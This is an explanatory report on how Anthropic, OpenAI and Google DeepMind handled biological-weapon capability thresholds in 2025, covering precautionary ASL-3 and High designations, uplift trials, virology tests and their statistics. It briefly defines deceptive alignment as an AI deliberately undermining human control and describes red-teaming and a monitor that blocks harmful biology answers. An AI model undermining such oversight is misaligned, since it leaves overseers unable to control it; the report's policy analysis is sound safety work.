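# Precautionary high-risk capability designations by frontier AI developers in 2025

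## Capability thresholds and what a precautionary designation is

A precautionary designation is an AI developer's decision to apply the safeguards reserved for a dangerous level of capability because it cannot rule out that a model has reached that level, even though it has not found that the model has. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under such a designation in May 2025. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. Both companies were concerned that someone with little training might use the model to build a biological weapon.

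Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a model without claiming to have demonstrated the danger they were guarding against. When Anthropic announced the new protections for Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. OpenAI similarly wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies had already published rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protection, which helps explain the restrictions. Much depends on what those rules require when the tests give no clear answer.

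### Thresholds, uplift and testing

The rules start from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. The developer sets these thresholds in advance. This matters because a developer that set a threshold after seeing its results could always place it just above them. The companies wrote these rules for themselves, and Anthropic (2026) still called its framework voluntary when it replaced the 2025 text with a third version in February 2026.

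The thresholds for biological weapons concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other resources alone, such as the internet. Suppose 4 in 100 untrained people could complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 10 in 100 could do so with a search engine and a model. The uplift would be 6 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. A model that accurately recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. None of the three thresholds described below specifies an amount of uplift. Their key words are "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial", and someone has to decide what those mean for a given model.

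Developers use indirect measures of risk because they cannot run the decisive experiment, which would be to let novices try to build a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides these measures into "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and involve red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, or studies in a physical laboratory.

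Much of this testing uses a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals, because refusals hide what the model can do. Refusals also stop protecting people once a user finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets round the refusals) or a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires testers to assume that both can happen. Testing without refusals can still understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or additional software may bring out more after release.

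Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that accompanies its release. Google calls its version a model card.

### The biological threshold in three frameworks

Three such sets of rules were in force in mid-2025: Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). In the table, "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

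| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 2.2, 14 May 2025 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 2.0, 4 February 2025 |
| Name of the level | CBRN-3 | High capability (biological and chemical) | CBRN uplift 1 |
| Degree of help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly assist" |
| Who receives it | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "novice" actors: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "a low-resourced actor" |
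| What it enables | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", through help with "dual-use scientific protocols" |
| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Not using generative AI |

The three levels are similar, but a model could in principle reach one and not another. OpenAI's level assumes a novice with a relevant background. Google DeepMind's assumes an actor with few resources and doesn't specify the actor's education. Anthropic's assumes an attacker who has funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the outset. The outcomes also differ, since OpenAI's level depends on the ability to make a known agent and Google DeepMind's on the ability to kill many people.

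Anthropic's wording of the threshold varies slightly. The main text of the policy uses "create/obtain and deploy", which suggests help along the whole path from acquisition to use. An appendix uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying", under which help with a single step might be enough. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's report on the Claude Opus 4 safeguards, uses both versions two pages apart. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It instead kept a list of capabilities of concern, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so outsiders cannot check a model against the full criterion.

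All three baselines are set in a world with weaker AI models or none. If a developer instead compared each new model with last year's, each might add so little risk that no single release would ever cross the threshold. With a fixed baseline, the small increases add up. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for choosing 2023, saying it wanted to know how much risk the current generation of models was creating. It admitted in the same footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Experimenters cannot give a control group the internet as it was two years earlier.

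### What happens when the tests do not settle it

Anthropic puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe enough for ordinary protection. When a model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing, the company carries out a comprehensive assessment. Staff must then make the case that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, and the case has four parts:

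- a map of the most likely and most damaging ways an attacker could use the model;
- tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results out of it;
- an informal forecast of how far the results will improve before the next round of testing.

If the case holds, the model stays under the company's baseline protections, called ASL-2. If it fails, Anthropic commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It moves the model to ASL-3, the next set of deployment and security protections, and checks that the model does not need the set above that. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case holds. Before releasing the model, they share their decision to do so with the board and the Long-Term Benefit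 Trust, an outside body.

In a footnote to this rule, Anthropic said it expected there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not show that its models were close to the threshold but also could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. Much of what happened in 2025 fit this description.

When it announced the Claude Opus 4 protections, Anthropic restated its obligation to apply the higher standard both to models that reach a threshold and to models it has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. It also read its policy as allowing it to release a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". This permission lets the company act before it has finished trying to clear a model, whereas the obligation applies when it has tried and failed.

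OpenAI's framework has no such default. Whether a model has reached a threshold depends on test results and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how trustworthy the tests are. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence, and the framework lists three options for what it may do next. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not crossed if the automated tests stayed under their preset scores, or ask for a deep dive. These options don't cover a model whose status is still unresolved after the deep dive. The closest provision is OpenAI's promise to start work on safeguards for a system that "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal determination. That is a weaker commitment than releasing the model under those safeguards.

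The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the full board can reverse them. These rules therefore allowed OpenAI to treat a model as High when its capability level was undetermined, but did not require it to.

Google DeepMind applies precaution earlier, before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). Its "early warning evaluations" have an alert threshold, a test result set below the CCL to leave a safety buffer, which "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again". The company may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is reducing the buffer. An alert obliges the company to assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. The plan can range from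 extra testing, for a model still far from the CCL, to a halt in deployment or development until adequate protections exist. The framework, archived by AGORA as *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), leaves approval of the plan to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and names three internal councils as examples.

The full process for protecting a released model, with a written safety case that a governance body must accept, attaches to models "reaching a CCL". For a model that has set off the alert and may or may not have reached the level, the response plan decides. Google DeepMind could have drafted this differently, and for another danger it did. Its first level for deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, applies when the developer "cannot rule out" that outcome without further protections. There, failure to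 exclude the danger is part of the definition. In the biological level it is absent. (A later version, 3.1, of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds a further category, "Tracked Capability Levels".)

### Ruled out, undetermined, ruled in

A developer rules out a capability by showing that the model lacks it, and rules it in by showing that the model has it. If the developer has shown neither, the capability is undetermined. These terms describe the state of the evidence rather than low, medium and high levels of danger, since a model whose capability is undetermined may turn out to be harmless.

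An invented example shows why the middle case, in which a capability is neither ruled out nor ruled in, matters. A developer has a test of 200 questions on fixing failed laboratory procedures. Its experts agree beforehand that a model scoring under 50 percent makes too many mistakes to guide a novice through the work. They also agree that a model scoring over 80 percent could do so, though real experts would be less willing to accept this. To allow for chance, the developer rules out the capability only if the entire 95 percent confidence interval for the score is below 50 percent, and rules it in only if the entire interval is above 80 percent.

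| Correct answers | Score and margin | Finding | Rule: safeguards unless ruled out | Rule: safeguards only if ruled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 200 | 40% (33 to 47) | Ruled out | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| 124 of 200 | 62% (55 to 69) | Undetermined | Stronger | Ordinary |
| 180 of 200 | 90% (86 to 94) | Ruled in | Stronger | Stronger |

The two rules agree at scores of 40 and 90 percent, but at 62 percent they lead to opposite release decisions for the same model on the same evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, staff could not make their case with a score of 62 percent, so the model would be released under ASL-3. If OpenAI had preset a score of 50 percent, its advisers would have to either declare that the model had crossed the threshold or ask for more research. If Google DeepMind had set its alert threshold at 50 percent, the score would trigger an alert, followed by a response plan.

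In practice, the middle band is wider than this. A written test cannot really establish that a model has the capability, because answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out, and making a weapon takes many procedures. A low score doesn't settle the question either if testing gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Question sets can rule out the capability fairly well in weak models, but they lose this use as models improve. Anthropic reported that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the thresholds. A company that wants to release a model on schedule is therefore likely to reach its release date before it has an answer.

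The case for a strict default depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above the threshold, *H* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the burden of the safeguards in money, delay and blocked legitimate work. The safeguards are worth having when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is fifty times *C*, a chance of just over 2 percent is enough. A ratio that large is plausible, because OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

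Nobody has measured *p* or *H*, and a large enough guess at *H* would make the same inequality justify restricting almost any model. Developers have also not agreed on how much remaining risk is acceptable, as METR (2025), an AI safety non-profit, noted in its comparison of company frameworks. None of the three biological thresholds states a value of *p* below which a model can be cleared, so the company that wants to sell the model decides what counts as "sufficiently far below".

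### Designation, crossing and early warning

A demonstrated crossing means that the developer has concluded that the model has the capability, which would need roughly the kind of evidence that a trial with human novices provides. A precautionary designation brings the same safeguards without that finding, so it is provisional in a way that a demonstrated crossing is not. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to lift the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4 if further study showed the model to be below the threshold. An early warning is weaker than either. It means that a test result has passed a preset mark and that the model may be near the capability threshold. The developer must then produce an assessment and a plan, and it may add safeguards under that plan without ever classifying the model as dangerous.

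The labels "ASL-3" and "High" name a level of protection or treatment. They don't show whether the developer found the danger or only failed to rule it out, which readers can learn only from the accompanying statement. The absence of a label is just as ambiguous. When Anthropic released a model with ordinary safeguards under its 2025 policy, it was in effect claiming to have shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. A developer that waits for proof of danger could release a model the same way without anyone having determined its abilities.

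## February to June 2025: models judged just short of the threshold

The mid-2025 designations followed months of warnings from the companies that made them. In February, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that they placed below their biological thresholds, but wrote in its system card that a later model might cross them. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections. OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it expected its models to become capable enough to help novices "in the near future".

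### Why Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its baseline protections because it judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. One team tested the model and wrote a report, which a second team criticised. The first results were mixed, so the process took longer than usual, with several extra rounds between the two teams before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

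The test closest to measuring uplift was a planning trial. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used basic internet resources, and a second group also had a version of the model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. Outside participants averaged 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27 and 57 percent, a factor of about 2.1 in both cases. Anthropic's threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at a factor of 2.8 and significant additional risk at 5.

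These numbers are less certain than they look. Anthropic gave the 50 percent score a margin of 21 points either way. If that margin describes uncertainty about the average, the range extends to 71 percent, which is almost three times the control score and above the limit of 2.8. No score could reach the mark of 5, because five times the control score of 24 percent is 120 percent. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised the same problem with Anthropic's next trial, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had derived both factors for a hypothetical "real-world" trial but applied them to a written one. It also ran the trial on earlier versions of the model and checked that the released version had similar scores on the automated tests.

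Anthropic had set marks in advance for most of its other biological tests too.

| Test | Mark for ASL-3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Average of 80% with the model | 50% and 57% |
| Long virology tasks, done by the model with tools | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 69.7% |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
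| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert level in every subdomain | Above the human baseline |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four | Too easy to rule anything out |

Anthropic acknowledged that the long virology tasks left the model's status undetermined. The general laboratory questions could no longer show that any strong model was below the threshold. The case for ASL-2 therefore relied on the planning trial, the weapons questions and three days of red-teaming by Deloitte's experts, who found errors that would have made a real attempt fail. One participant in the planning trial scored 91 percent, but Anthropic reported that nobody had produced a convincing plan free of critical failures, so a plan could apparently satisfy most of the grading scheme and still not work.

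Anthropic found that the model gave better advice on key steps than its predecessor, made fewer mistakes on critical ones, and could sustain longer exchanges about a whole task. The company responded by speeding up work on classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful exchanges.

After the launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It explained in May that it wanted the protections ready before they became mandatory and expected to need practice in running them. The precaution applied to Claude Opus 4 was therefore partly planned in advance, regardless of the model's scores.

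### OpenAI's models "on the cusp"

Deep research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. It ran on an early version of o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI classified it in February under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which had four risk levels from Low to Critical and allowed release only if the risk with safeguards in place was Medium or below. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for biological and chemical threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company added that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do the same, which would be rated High.

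In April OpenAI released o3 itself and a smaller model, o4-mini. They were the first models it classified under version 2 of the framework, and the Safety Advisory Group found that neither reached High in any category. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* repeated the "on the cusp" warning from February almost unchanged. Google would later report an alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber skills, but OpenAI had no comparable formal status for a model this close to the threshold.

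The biology results came from four sets of questions.

| Test | Human comparison | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, multiple choice | Average of 40% | Above it, as was the older GPT-4o |
| 108 laboratory protocols with an error to fix, short answers | Scientists with PhDs: median 42%, consensus 54% | All below 54%; only o3 with browsing and without refusals beat 42% |
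| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80th-percentile PhD 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
| Long questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Over 20% at every stage without refusals |

OpenAI wrote that, on the long questions, the versions without refusals seemed able to assemble relevant information for all five stages. It did not publish a cutoff score for High on any of the four tests, so readers can see how o3 compared with scientists but not how far it was from the threshold.

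OpenAI also added a second AI system, which the classification did not require, to monitor conversations for biological and chemical risk and block o3's answers when necessary. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours trying to get harmful biological help and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but four of these conversations, or 98.7 percent. The simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring to deal with them.

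In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected some of o3's successors to reach that level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). He was concerned that novices would copy threats that experts already understand, and did not yet expect entirely new ones. He also thought that a detection system with 99 percent performance would fall short, a demanding standard compared with April's 98.7 percent.

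OpenAI conceded in the same notice that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. It still planned to train models to give the general public high-level explanations of sensitive biology without step-by-step instructions, monitor every product that used its frontier models, and suspend users who sought harmful help. It would also pair red-teamers who knew how to break safeguards with biologists who could judge whether the answers were dangerous. OpenAI had already applied early versions of these measures to o3, which it still classified below High.

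### The Virology Capabilities Test

The strongest public evidence about o3 came from outside OpenAI. In April 2025, Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported on a new test by researchers at SecureBio (a pandemic-prevention non-profit), the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix failed virology experiments. Many questions include an image. In the hardest format, which Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. For example, if a question showed a photograph of a failed cell culture and listed five possible explanations, someone who guessed true or false for each would get the whole question right about once in 32 tries.

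The test measures practical laboratory knowledge because textbook facts are already easy to find. Novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. The test's makers therefore wrote practical questions and tried to make the answers impossible to find online. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers for the research organisation Epoch AI, considered it much more informative than the two other tests that developers used most. One of those often resembled a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, includes questions based on published protocols with errors planted in them, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

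Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on the test's questions within their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an online summary of the work. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, and it outperformed 94 percent of the experts when compared with each on questions from that expert's specialty. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 also scored twice as well as expert virologists on the questions without images. The best model score on those questions more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released in April 2025.

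This is good evidence that o3 could advise on laboratory problems better than most specialists under the same conditions. It doesn't measure uplift, because no novice took part. A novice would also have to notice that an experiment has failed, describe the failure accurately and carry out the correction by hand.

Neither o3's score nor the experts' translates directly into a chance of success in the laboratory. o3 scored 43.8 percent, so it got more than half of the questions wrong, and a novice would struggle to tell which answers those were. But the experts scored lower, and they presumably still manage to run experiments, since in a laboratory they can try again or ask a colleague.

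Ho and Berg thought strong results on question sets were generally ambiguous, but that beating experts on this test lent "special credibility" to the claim that current models could meaningfully help amateurs. In their view, o3's result removed one of the better reasons for ruling out such uplift.

### The dispute over o3

Zachary Stein-Perlman, who analyses AI companies' safety claims, objected in July 2025 that OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not already give novices meaningful uplift. He pointed to the 94 percent result and argued that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in its earlier models. He also observed that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had just decided to treat as High, performed much like o3 on the company's tests. If so, a jump in test scores cannot explain why one model was High and the other was not. (OpenAI's own argument at that point was that a series of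 small gains had added up.)

In April, OpenAI had given a thin reason for placing o3 and o4-mini below its High threshold. It wrote that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, but that this risk was limited because such experts "already have significant domain expertise". The High threshold concerns help to novices, and on that OpenAI said only that its models were on the cusp of reaching it.

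OpenAI could have used the test results to defend its judgement more fully. Both models scored below the expert consensus on fixing protocols and on unwritten know-how. The protocol test required short written answers, which OpenAI considered harder and more realistic than multiple choice, and nearly every version of the models scored below the median scientist. A novice who gets stuck in a laboratory needs that kind of answer, because there is no list of options to choose from. However, the questions came from the LAB-Bench set with planted errors that Ho and Berg found unconvincing. The consensus of a group of PhD scientists is also an odd standard for a threshold about novices, because a model can do worse than the group and still be far better than anything a novice would otherwise have.

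Stein-Perlman's objection is hard to answer if a developer must rule a capability out before releasing a model with ordinary safeguards. OpenAI's framework contained no such requirement, so the Safety Advisory Group could see strong but inconclusive results and still decide that o3 had not reached the threshold. Even a stricter rule might not have made the virology score decisive, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also beaten the human baseline on that test and Anthropic cleared it on other grounds. But Anthropic could cite a trial with human participants and say what result would have worried it, whereas all four biology tests that OpenAI reported for o3 were question sets. The objection is valid as a complaint that OpenAI did not explain its decision, but it does not settle whether o3 gave novices any real help.

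Because OpenAI classified o3 as below High, its framework did not require a Safeguards Report, in which staff explain how the safeguards reduce the risk and which the Safety Advisory Group then reviews. In the spring of 2025, o3 had some of the new protections, including a monitor that could block dangerous answers, but OpenAI did not have to show that the monitor was good enough for a model that could help a novice build a weapon.

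## May 2025: Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Opus 4, the more capable of the two, became the first Claude model under ASL-3, with classifiers to block harmful exchanges about weapons and tighter security around its weights. Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, like every earlier Claude model, because Anthropic judged that it had not improved enough to need the ASL-3 measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes those measures as "a precautionary, provisional action", taken because the company could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for them.

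### The stated reasons

Anthropic had three reasons for applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It wanted to have the protections ready early and to learn by running them. Those two reasons predated the release and had little to do with Opus 4's test scores. The third reason was that the tests did not rule out the need for the protections.

Anthropic described the order of events in two ways. Its announcement said it had "proactively decided" on ASL-3 in the lead-up to the release, while the system card said its failure to rule out the capability "led to our precautionary decision". Both can be true if the company prepared the protections first and then found no grounds for leaving them off. But if Anthropic would probably have used ASL-3 anyway, the Opus 4 decision is weak evidence of where the company sets the threshold. The Sonnet 4 decision is more informative, because Anthropic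 could release that model under ASL-2 only by making the case that it was far enough below the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but that the company felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, 2025). He said Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" when the answer was unclear. He had in mind a novice terrorist, like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, who might use a model to make a far more destructive weapon than he could have made alone.

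Kaplan went further in the same interview, saying that someone could try to synthesise a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic was more guarded in the system card, where it wrote that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. It said its best estimates came from a probabilistic model but gave no figures from it.

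If Anthropic cannot rule out that a model needs ASL-3 protections, its policy requires it to delay release until those protections exist. Claude was bringing in over $2 billion in annualised revenue at the time, according to Perrigo, and Anthropic argued that the risk of losing customers during a delay gave it a commercial reason to build safeguards early. That incentive works only if Anthropic holds itself to the policy, since nobody outside the company could penalise it for a breach.

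### Why the consequences weighed so heavily

Kaplan pointed out that most attacks open to a terrorist might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions. Anthropic expanded on this in September 2025 in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* A virus can spread far beyond its first target, so a successful attack differs in kind from one with a conventional weapon. The material obstacles have also been shrinking as DNA synthesis gets cheaper and laboratory supplies become more standardised. If materials are less of a barrier, more of the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of knowing what to do, which a model could reduce.

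Anthropic also explained why it regarded a model as more than a faster search engine. The internet is full of contradictory information, and a capable enough model, unlike a website, can help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure.

Anthropic placed AI-assisted biological weapons among low-probability, high-impact scenarios. It acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk and even about whether they could estimate it meaningfully. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the possibility of AI helping people to make and use such weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established".

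In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic treated *H*, the harm that safeguards would prevent, as enormous and admitted that it could not measure *p*, the chance that the model was above the threshold. That is a reasonable basis for acting on a small *p*, but it does not help much in choosing between models. A pandemic would be just as bad if the attacker had used Sonnet 4, so severity alone would have put both models under ASL-3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet before them. To justify treating Opus 4 differently, Anthropic needed evidence that it was more likely than the other models to help an attacker succeed.

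### The planning trial

Anthropic designed most of its tests to rule the capability out, and it gave these tests priority for both new models. A test that could rule the capability in requires a model to do dangerous tasks reliably, which usually means running a trial with people, and Anthropic described such tests as much harder to carry out. It was therefore unlikely to conclude that Opus 4 definitely had the capability, and more likely to either clear the model or leave the question open.

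The most direct evidence came from a new round of the planning trial that Anthropic had run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

The design was much the same as in February. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the key steps of each plan. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Participants with Claude could use its research tools and its extended thinking mode, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them no hints about which tools to use or how to use them.

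| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans of those who used Opus 4. Anthropic later added that participants who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, produced plans with substantially fewer critical failures than the control group did.

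Whether that is reassuring depends partly on the time limit. Anthropic's safeguards report describes a threat model in which a non-expert consults an AI model dozens of times over weeks or months. Someone with that much time could find and correct mistakes that ruined a plan written in two days. On the other hand, the participants only had to write a plan. They did not have to obtain materials, do lab work or keep going after an experiment failed, and a good plan might be useless to someone who could not do those things.

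Anthropic had tested bench work once, in a small 2024 pilot that it described in its September post. Eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. The result also raised the possibility that hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than many experts had assumed. The pilot was too small and its protocols too easy to firmly establish either a lack of uplift or a weaker barrier, and Anthropic was by then co-sponsoring a much larger laboratory study.

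The written trial's results did at least depart from those of a 2023 experiment with a similar design, which had found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with language models and plans they wrote with the internet alone. Anthropic described its results as an important update to that finding.

### How close 2.53 was to the line

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 in the trial was below both thresholds Anthropic had used in February, 2.8 for the limit of acceptable risk and 5 for significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25 percent, so the Opus 4 group would have needed 70 percent to reach the lower threshold, and it scored 63. Anthropic nevertheless found the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". In effect, it applied a margin below the lower threshold, but it did not specify how wide the margin was.

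Some margin was sensible in such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22 percent, the same 63 percent would have produced a ratio of 2.86, just over the threshold. In a group of eight to ten people, one or two weaker participants could easily account for a three-point difference.

Anthropic did not publish a margin of error for the ratios or explain what its ± signs meant. The following rough estimate, which is not Anthropic's, assumes that ±13 is a 95 percent confidence interval for each average. The standard error is then 13/1.96, or about 6.6 points, which is 27 percent of the control score and 11 percent of the Opus 4 score. For a ratio of two independent averages, these relative errors combine approximately as √(0.27² + 0.11²), which is 0.29. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.56, and *e*^0.56 is 1.75. Dividing and multiplying the Opus 4 ratio by 1.75 gives a range of about 1.4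 to 4.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because the same error is a larger share of its lower score.

The ± might instead be the standard deviation of individual scores, which measures how much participants differed from one another. If so, with nine people in each group, the averages would be more precise and the ranges narrower.

| If ± means | Range for Sonnet 4 | Range for Opus 4 |
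|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the average | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.1 to 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.6 |

On either reading of the ±, the range for Opus 4 includes 2.8, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not clear it. The result for Sonnet 4 depends on what the symbol means, which the system card does not explain. If the ± is a standard deviation, the whole range for Sonnet 4 lies below 2.8, and the trial supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently. If it is a 95 percent interval, the trial did not clear Sonnet 4 either.

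The upper line was as far out of reach as it had been in February, since a control score of 25 percent limits the ratio to 4 if scores stop at 100 percent. Ho and Berg pointed out that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Anthropic also stated the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, the target becomes 105 percent, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg suggested a formula that would reconcile the two versions:

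raw uplift = (score with the model − control score) / score with the model

A ratio of 5 then gives 0.8 whatever the control score, because (5 − 1)/5 is 0.8. Opus 4's value is 0.60, and the acceptable line is 0.64. They found this definition less natural than a simple difference, and it does not remove the ceiling. If scores cannot exceed 100 percent, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 or been inconclusive, but it could not have shown that the model posed significant additional risk by Anthropic's definition.

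Anthropic considered it conservative to judge a written trial by thresholds meant for a real-world one, because writing a plan leaves out many practical difficulties. It does leave them out, but scores on a written trial can also understate how much a model helps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and an unaided novice has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If a model raises the chance at each step to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to about 35 percent, more than three times as high, although the score for each step has risen by only an eighth. Deloitte's rubric awarded marks for key steps, so a modest ratio of marks could correspond to a larger ratio of successful attacks, or to no successes at all if every plan contained a fatal mistake.

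Deloitte had also revised its rubric since February, which lowered the uplift ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 2.1 to 1.53, but Anthropic left the lines at 2.8 and 5. If the old rubric had raised the Opus 4 ratio by the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, well above the acceptable line. That figure is only a guess, because the revision may not have affected a stronger model equally. Still, the ratio can change too much with the grading scheme to suit a line defined to one decimal place.

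### The other tests

Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations of Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested several versions of each model during training and compiled all their scores in a report for its chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's published system card mostly gives results for the final models.

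| Test | Anthropic's mark | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 | Better on 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four sets | Approaching it on three | At or above it on three, well below on one |

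In the long virology tasks, a model with software tools works through a realistic process from start to finish, covering both workflow design and laboratory protocols. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on the first task, above Anthropic's threshold for ruling the capability in. Anthropic wrote only that the results on both tasks increased its concern.

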